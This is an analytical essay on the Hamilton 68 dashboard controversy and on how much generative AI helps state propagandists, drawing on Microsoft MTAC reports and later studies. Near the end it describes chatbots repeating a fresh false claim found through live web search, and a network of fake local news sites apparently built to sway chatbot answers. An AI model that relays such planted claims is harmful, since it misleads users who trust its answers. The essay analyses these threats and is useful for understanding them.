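After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Taibbi was among the journalists who gained access to its internal documents. On 27 January 2023 he published *Move Over, Jayson Blair* in Racket News, whose title compares the dashboard to a reporter notorious for inventing stories. He revealed that in late 2017 Twitter had used the dashboard's requests for data to work out which accounts were on the secret list. Twitter found 644 accounts, 86 per cent of them English-language. Only 36 had registered in Russia, and many of those were associated with RT. Between a fifth and a third of the 644 were almost inactive or looked like spam, and these were not amplifying the real accounts.

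Twitter's staff concluded that most of the accounts belonged to "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. One wrote that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, complained that the dashboard wrongly branded genuine right-leaning users as Russian bots. He wanted to tell the Alliance that Twitter would publish the list if it didn't, but colleagues urged caution and the company stayed quiet. The list included the conservative writer David Horowitz; Joe Lauria, the editor of the left-leaning *Consortium News*; and a British satirist. Twitter's policy chief followed the satirist and could not remember seeing any tweets about Russia from that account.

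Taibbi said this "was not faulty science. It was a scam." He accused the team of presenting the ordinary conversations of real people, most of them American, as Russian scheming.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied the same day with a *Fact Sheet*, saying it had never selected accounts for being Russian or bots. It said the list represented a network that was aimed at Americans and engaged with Russian propaganda, "wittingly or unwittingly", so real Americans were bound to be on it. It also denied running a blacklist, saying it had never shared the names in a way that could have silenced anyone.

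In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, Taibbi attributed the reply to Watts as well and complained that neither the Alliance nor the German Marshall Fund had answered his questions before publication. The Alliance had told The Washington Times (2023) that its methodology "never claimed this network represented 'Russian bots'". Taibbi gave a stronger answer in Racket News' *Hamilton 68*, where he quoted the "Bots and Trolls" heading from the original page. The Alliance's claim is true of the methodology statement, but the heading would have led most visitors to think otherwise.

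### Where the criticism holds

The selection method was a reasonable way to find accounts that behave alike, and on foreign policy it seems to have found what the team was looking for. In tweets about Syria and Ukraine, the accounts linked to RT more than to any other site. But in tweets that mentioned Trump or the National Football League, nearly all the most common links led to American sites, mostly right-leaning ones. On those subjects, which many of the headlines were about, nobody could tell from the charts what Russia wanted and what American conservatives were already saying. The Alliance acknowledged this in its first-year report, writing that some of the activity probably mirrored wider trends and that it could not tell when from its data alone. It was less candid in its 2023 defence, which said that the leading hashtags and phrases concerned Ukraine, Russia and Syria on almost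 every day. The 2018 report had said that such topics were rarely the most discussed on a given day.

The secrecy of the list is harder to judge. Taibbi thinks the team hid it because it was embarrassing, but Berger said from the start that one reason was the risk of accusing people wrongly, and publication would have exposed private citizens to abuse. The team could still have let outside researchers examine the list in confidence, or published the number of accounts in each category. Instead, the public had to rely on the team's assurances, which do not quite agree. Berger wrote in 2017 that the team had "manually reviewed the final list", but the Alliance said in 2023 that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts". Taibbi's claim that "nobody looked at the list" goes beyond either statement, but an accuracy of 98 per cent looks doubtful if the review was partial.

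The criticism of Hamilton 68 is strongest on how it was described to the public, which is also where Watts bears the most responsibility. The caveats were accurate, but the heading on the page contradicted them, and Watts left them out when a radio presenter asked him directly about certainty.

Journalists and politicians had little excuse for misreading Hamilton 68, since its methodology statement was public, and they had even less after the clarifications. They and the Alliance share the blame in the case of #ReleaseTheMemo, a hashtag calling for the publication of a Republican memo critical of the FBI. In January 2018 Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff wrote to Twitter and Facebook about Russian activity around the hashtag, citing the Alliance. Roth checked the accounts behind the first 50 tweets and found no sign of a Russian affiliation. The Alliance says that its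 analysis at the time put the Russian-linked share of engagement at "a very, very small percentage". But one of its analysts, Bret Schafer, had told the Associated Press that the network's push was "the most coordinated such effort" since the launch, according to the Wikipedia article *Alliance for Securing Democracy*. Twitter's later data contained over 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts it tied to foreign operations, so those accounts took part in the campaign, though they may not have started it.

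The charge of fraud needs evidence that the builders knew their description was false, and the documents Taibbi published do not contain any. They record what Twitter's staff thought, and Twitter had its own reasons to play down Russian activity. The figure of 36 accounts does not settle how many Russia ran, because Russian trolls posing as Americans would try not to register from Russia. The judgement that most of the accounts were genuine is more telling, but Taibbi did not publish the full list or the analysis of each account. Comparing the 644 names with the thousands of troll accounts that Twitter released in 2018 would give a minimum number for those run from Russia, but neither Taibbi's article nor the Alliance's fact sheet includes that comparison.

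## How much does Watts think generative AI helps state propagandists, and does the evidence agree?

In 2017 Watts told senators that people, "not artificial intelligence", had produced Russia's success. His view had changed little by September 2024, when anyone could use tools such as ChatGPT. He thought generative AI helped state propagandists make more material and translate it cheaply, but that much of the material was poor and that people still invented the stories that spread.

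Watts said this in a conference talk, and the evidence for it is in reports that MTAC published under its own name. It is fair to treat the 2024 reports as his view too, because he repeated their main findings in public. But nothing on record connects him with what Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 publications say about AI.

### Five conditions for a successful fake

Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (April 2024) gives MTAC's fullest account of how much generative AI helps state propagandists. It draws on cases MTAC's analysts had been logging in which Russia, Iran and China used the technology. AI content rarely reached many people, and it fooled them in only a few cases. This did not bear out the common fear that a polished deepfake video would deceive a whole electorate. Fake news stories that carried a real news organisation's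 logo, an old Russian trick, drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the team had assessed.

The analysts named five conditions that make an AI fake more likely to work, one of which is that the AI adds to real material. Deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky had become routine, and viewers often debunked them quickly because nearly everything in them was false. A synthetic voice laid over authentic footage is more convincing and cheaper to make.

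Fake audio works better than fake video. Recordings of a person's voice are easier to find, imitating a voice takes less computing power, and a listener has fewer clues to check. MTAC's example was a fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová, which circulated during a Slovak election campaign.

Fakes are also more likely to fool people in private than in public, because on a public platform somebody usually recognises the old footage or notices an oddity and points it out. A person who receives the same fake in a phone call or a direct message has nobody to ask.

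Crises help propagandists because people are easier to deceive when they are frightened or the facts are not yet clear. During the 2023 wildfires on Maui, Hawaii, accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party posted AI-generated images as part of a coordinated campaign.

The last condition is that the target is little known. American voters have seen hundreds of videos of a presidential candidate and will notice when one looks wrong, but few know what a local election worker sounds like.

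The evidence for these conditions is uneven. MTAC named real cases for audio and for crises, but did not show that the Maui images deceived anyone. Its examples of the election worker, the phone call and the direct message were hypothetical. MTAC also did not say how many of the conditions a fake needs. This makes the list hard to refute, because a fake that fails will usually have lacked at least one. The list is more useful as a guide to where analysts should look than as a tested theory.

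Along with its findings, MTAC warned that if someone did launch a sophisticated deepfake against the November election, they would probably make it with a tool that had not yet reached the market.

### Watts at the Billington summit

At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in early September 2024, Watts said MTAC had logged hundreds of cases of states using AI over the previous 14 months. According to Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*, he said all the Russian groups his team had seen had tried deepfakes and then "moved back to bread and butter, small video manipulations". One such manipulation is putting a real news agency's logo on a propaganda video. A more ambitious Russian effort used an imitation of Tom Cruise's voice to narrate a fake documentary attacking the Paris Olympics.

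China used AI more heavily but had little success. Its campaigns included synthetic news anchors arguing against Taiwanese independence and fake audio of a Taiwanese politician endorsing a rival. Watts said Chinese operatives "always struggle with cultural context" because they have less experience abroad than the Russians.

Watts thought the most valuable and most overlooked use of language models was producing more content in foreign languages. He considered them weak at creativity, saying of narratives that stick with an audience, "I've never seen an AI come up with one yet."

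The Washington Times (2024) quoted Watts as saying that audiences had been "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes in crowds" but "it's when they're alone that they tend to get duped". He added that fake audio was easier to make than other fakes and had more impact, especially in a crisis.

MTAC's last report before the election, Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), supported the talk by comparing two Russian videos about Vice President Kamala Harris. The first used an AI-generated voice to make Harris appear to say that Donald Trump could not "even die with dignity". It received tens of thousands of views after a correspondent for RT posted it. The second was a staged video accusing Harris of a hit-and-run, and it received millions of impressions. It came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads invented stories through staged videos and fake news sites. MTAC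 concluded that simple techniques had much more impact than AI.

That may be right, but the comparison is weak. Storm-1516 has a practised network for spreading its videos, so the difference could come from distribution as much as from technique. A third video, which accused Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of sexual assault, had nearly five million views on X within 24 hours. MTAC attributed it to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence and saw signs of manipulation, but researchers disagreed about what kind and how much. If AI played a large part in it, then one of the most successful fakes in the report relied heavily on AI.

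Watts's last post on Microsoft's blog is the October 2024 report, and he appears to have made no public statement about AI in 2025 or 2026.

### More AI, but how much more?

States have clearly used more AI since then. In its 2025 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) plotted the number of AI-made items that it attributed to state groups each month. The figure for July 2025 was over 200. Klepper (2025), for the Associated Press, reported that this was more than double the number for July 2024, while Zhou (2025), for *The Epoch Times*, reported that it was more than four times as many. Microsoft presents the monthly counts as a graph and states no ratio, so the safe reading is that the number at least doubled, which is consistent with both reports.

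Watts's figure also suggests a rise. Even if "hundreds" of cases in 14 months meant 900, the average would be about 64 a month, though he may have counted cases differently.

The monthly count does not measure reach, because a video with ten viewers adds as much to the total as one with ten million. Hamilton 68 had already shown how easily people mistake activity for influence. The count also depends on how hard analysts look, and the malicious use of AI had become one of MTAC's two areas of work. Seven weeks before the 2025 report came out, Microsoft had summed up MTAC's approach as "We analyze impact, not output", but the monthly count measures output. The report also gives average impact scores out of ten for China, Iran and Russia, but these do not show how many people saw anything.

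Microsoft still concluded that combining AI with conventional hacking techniques had made operations "easier to scale, more effective, and harder to trace". It also described "AI-first actors", groups that rely mainly on AI and try to flood the internet with synthetic material until audiences stop reacting and detection systems cannot keep up. The count supports the claim about scale but not the claim about effectiveness, which would need evidence about audiences.

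Microsoft (2026) opened its next Digital Defense Report, which covers the year to June 2026, with a statement that concentrated on how AI speeds up hacking and lowers its cost. The statement included no new figure for AI-made propaganda.

### Video has caught up

Watts's judgements on video are now the most out of date. "Video is tough," he said at Billington, adding that even with generators such as OpenAI's Sora, "the technology is mostly not quite there". At the time, synthetic faces and gestures often looked inhuman.

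By late 2025 that was no longer a safe assumption. In *OpenAI's Sora*, a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, Sora produced videos for 16 of 20 false claims and refused the other four. NBC News' *As war with Russia drags on* described realistic AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers who seemed ready to give up. A NewsGuard analyst told NBC that many of the videos had no visual inconsistencies and that even the best detection software sometimes struggled. Nobody has established who made the videos, so although they show what AI tools can do, they are only weak evidence of how Russia has used those tools.

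Other cases involve Russian campaigns. BBC's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* describes a network known as Matryoshka, after the nesting dolls, because it wraps a false claim in layers of reposts from old or hacked accounts. In October 2026, researchers also linked a video that was probably AI-generated to Storm-1516. So Watts described Russia's retreat from deepfakes accurately enough in 2024, but the retreat did not last. MTAC was right to warn about better tools, although they came too late for the election it had in mind.

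Crowds may still be able to expose fakes, because people on a public platform can also ask who posted a video and whether anyone else has reported the same event. Better image quality doesn't help a propagandist with either question. But Watts explained the crowd's success mainly by saying that a fake of a familiar person "isn't quite right", and that clue is disappearing.

### Inventing stories and winning arguments

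The claim about creativity has held up better. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explained their study of Storm-1516 in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Over a year and a half, they followed 11 false stories accusing Zelensky of corruption, most of which claimed that he or his wife had bought luxuries. Each story contained a word rarely used before in posts about Zelensky, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained that word. Before the yacht story appeared, for example, the share was practically zero. Across the stories, it averaged about 8 per cent in the week after release.

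That is a remarkable share for a fabricated claim, but it is a share of posts rather than readers, and a post that mocked or debunked the Cartier story would still contain the word. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Linvill said that Storm-1516 aims to change what people talk about rather than what they believe, and that politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion.

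Linvill credited the spread of the stories to social media influencers, whom the Russians use much as marketing companies do. His account resembles the method Watts described in 2017, in which a planted story passes through sympathetic accounts until ordinary people repeat it. It also fits the view that a good story and a way to spread it matter more than advanced technology. But the researchers did not test whether AI could have invented the stories, and the study does not show how Storm-1516 wrote them.

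States have also used AI for higher-level work than Watts described. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to mass-produce articles. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Drozdiak that such tools could help foreign states plan operations and choose audiences, which he called "a significant evolution in the threat" (*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, 2026).

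Some campaigns have gone further and left nearly everything to AI. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel built hundreds of AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messages, with minimal human involvement. Breaking Defense's 2024 summary of Watts's view, that AI mostly assisted "on the margins", does not describe these campaigns. They were crude, however, and DiResta still treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion.

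In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive in conversation than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not contradict what Watts said about narratives, because answering a person's objections is a different task from creating a rumour striking enough for strangers to pass on. But it does count against any broader claim that AI-written messages are weak. It also makes MTAC's point about private settings more important, because a person talking to a chatbot is alone with it, although propagandists would still have to get people into the conversation.

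### When a chatbot repeats the lie

The Storm-1516 video of October 2026 spread by a route that MTAC's five conditions don't include. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, described what happened next in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

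The next morning, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether Talarico had faced an accusation of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did Google's Gemini and AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results. The pages that AI Overview cited did not discuss the accusation. Brandt explains this as a "data void", in which reliable outlets have not yet written about a new claim, so a chatbot may find only the false version.

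The five conditions concern how people judge a fake they see or hear. Here a user could absorb the claim without seeing the video, so a convincing face or voice would make no difference. The claim would come as an answer to the user's question, from a tool they may trust more than a stranger on X. The private setting comes closest to covering this case, but MTAC had phone calls and direct messages in mind.

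How much this matters is not yet clear. Nobody has published how many users received the false answer, and Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident. Someone else seems to be trying to influence chatbots on purpose. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reported on a network of fake local news sites in 14 states that researchers believe was built to influence chatbots' answers about election races. Microsoft had listed attempts to plant misleading material in AI training data among the new trends of 2025. But the Talarico claim reached the chatbots within a day, which suggests they found it through live web searches. Removing false material from training data would not prevent that.

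### What MTAC can see, and what Microsoft sells

MTAC's findings depend on what the team detects. A fake that fools everyone never enters the log, so the log will tend to make audiences look better at spotting fakes than they are. Translated or AI-written text is especially easy to miss because it has no distorted face or robotic voice, so MTAC's counts may understate the use that Watts considered most valuable. The agent campaigns of 2026 add another blind spot because they ran on Chinese models that anyone can download. An operator who runs such a model on their own computers leaves no record with the company that made it.

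Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells generative AI, including Copilot, and so benefits if people think the dangers are small, but it also sells security products. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) warned that states were using more AI in influence operations and presented AI as a valuable tool for defenders. The reassuring message of 2024 and the alarming one of 2025 each suited a different part of the business, so readers cannot tell from the commercial interest alone whether the findings understate or overstate the danger.

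People outside Microsoft reached similar conclusions. In September 2024, US intelligence officials said that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2025, the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that fears about AI's effect on elections had been overblown. Because neither the officials nor the researchers had AI products to sell, their agreement makes it unlikely that Microsoft's commercial interest explains Watts's conclusion. However, the intelligence agencies and MTAC were following many of the same Russian operations and could have missed the same things.

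The officials' conclusion may not last, given their reasons for it. They said the risk depended on whether foreign states could get round the restrictions in AI tools unnoticed, build sophisticated models of their own, or target and spread the material well, and that those states were behind on all three. Two years later, downloadable models had largely removed the need to get round restrictions and made it much less important for states to build their own models. Spreading the material well remained difficult, and there is little sign that the crude agent campaigns of 2026 managed it.
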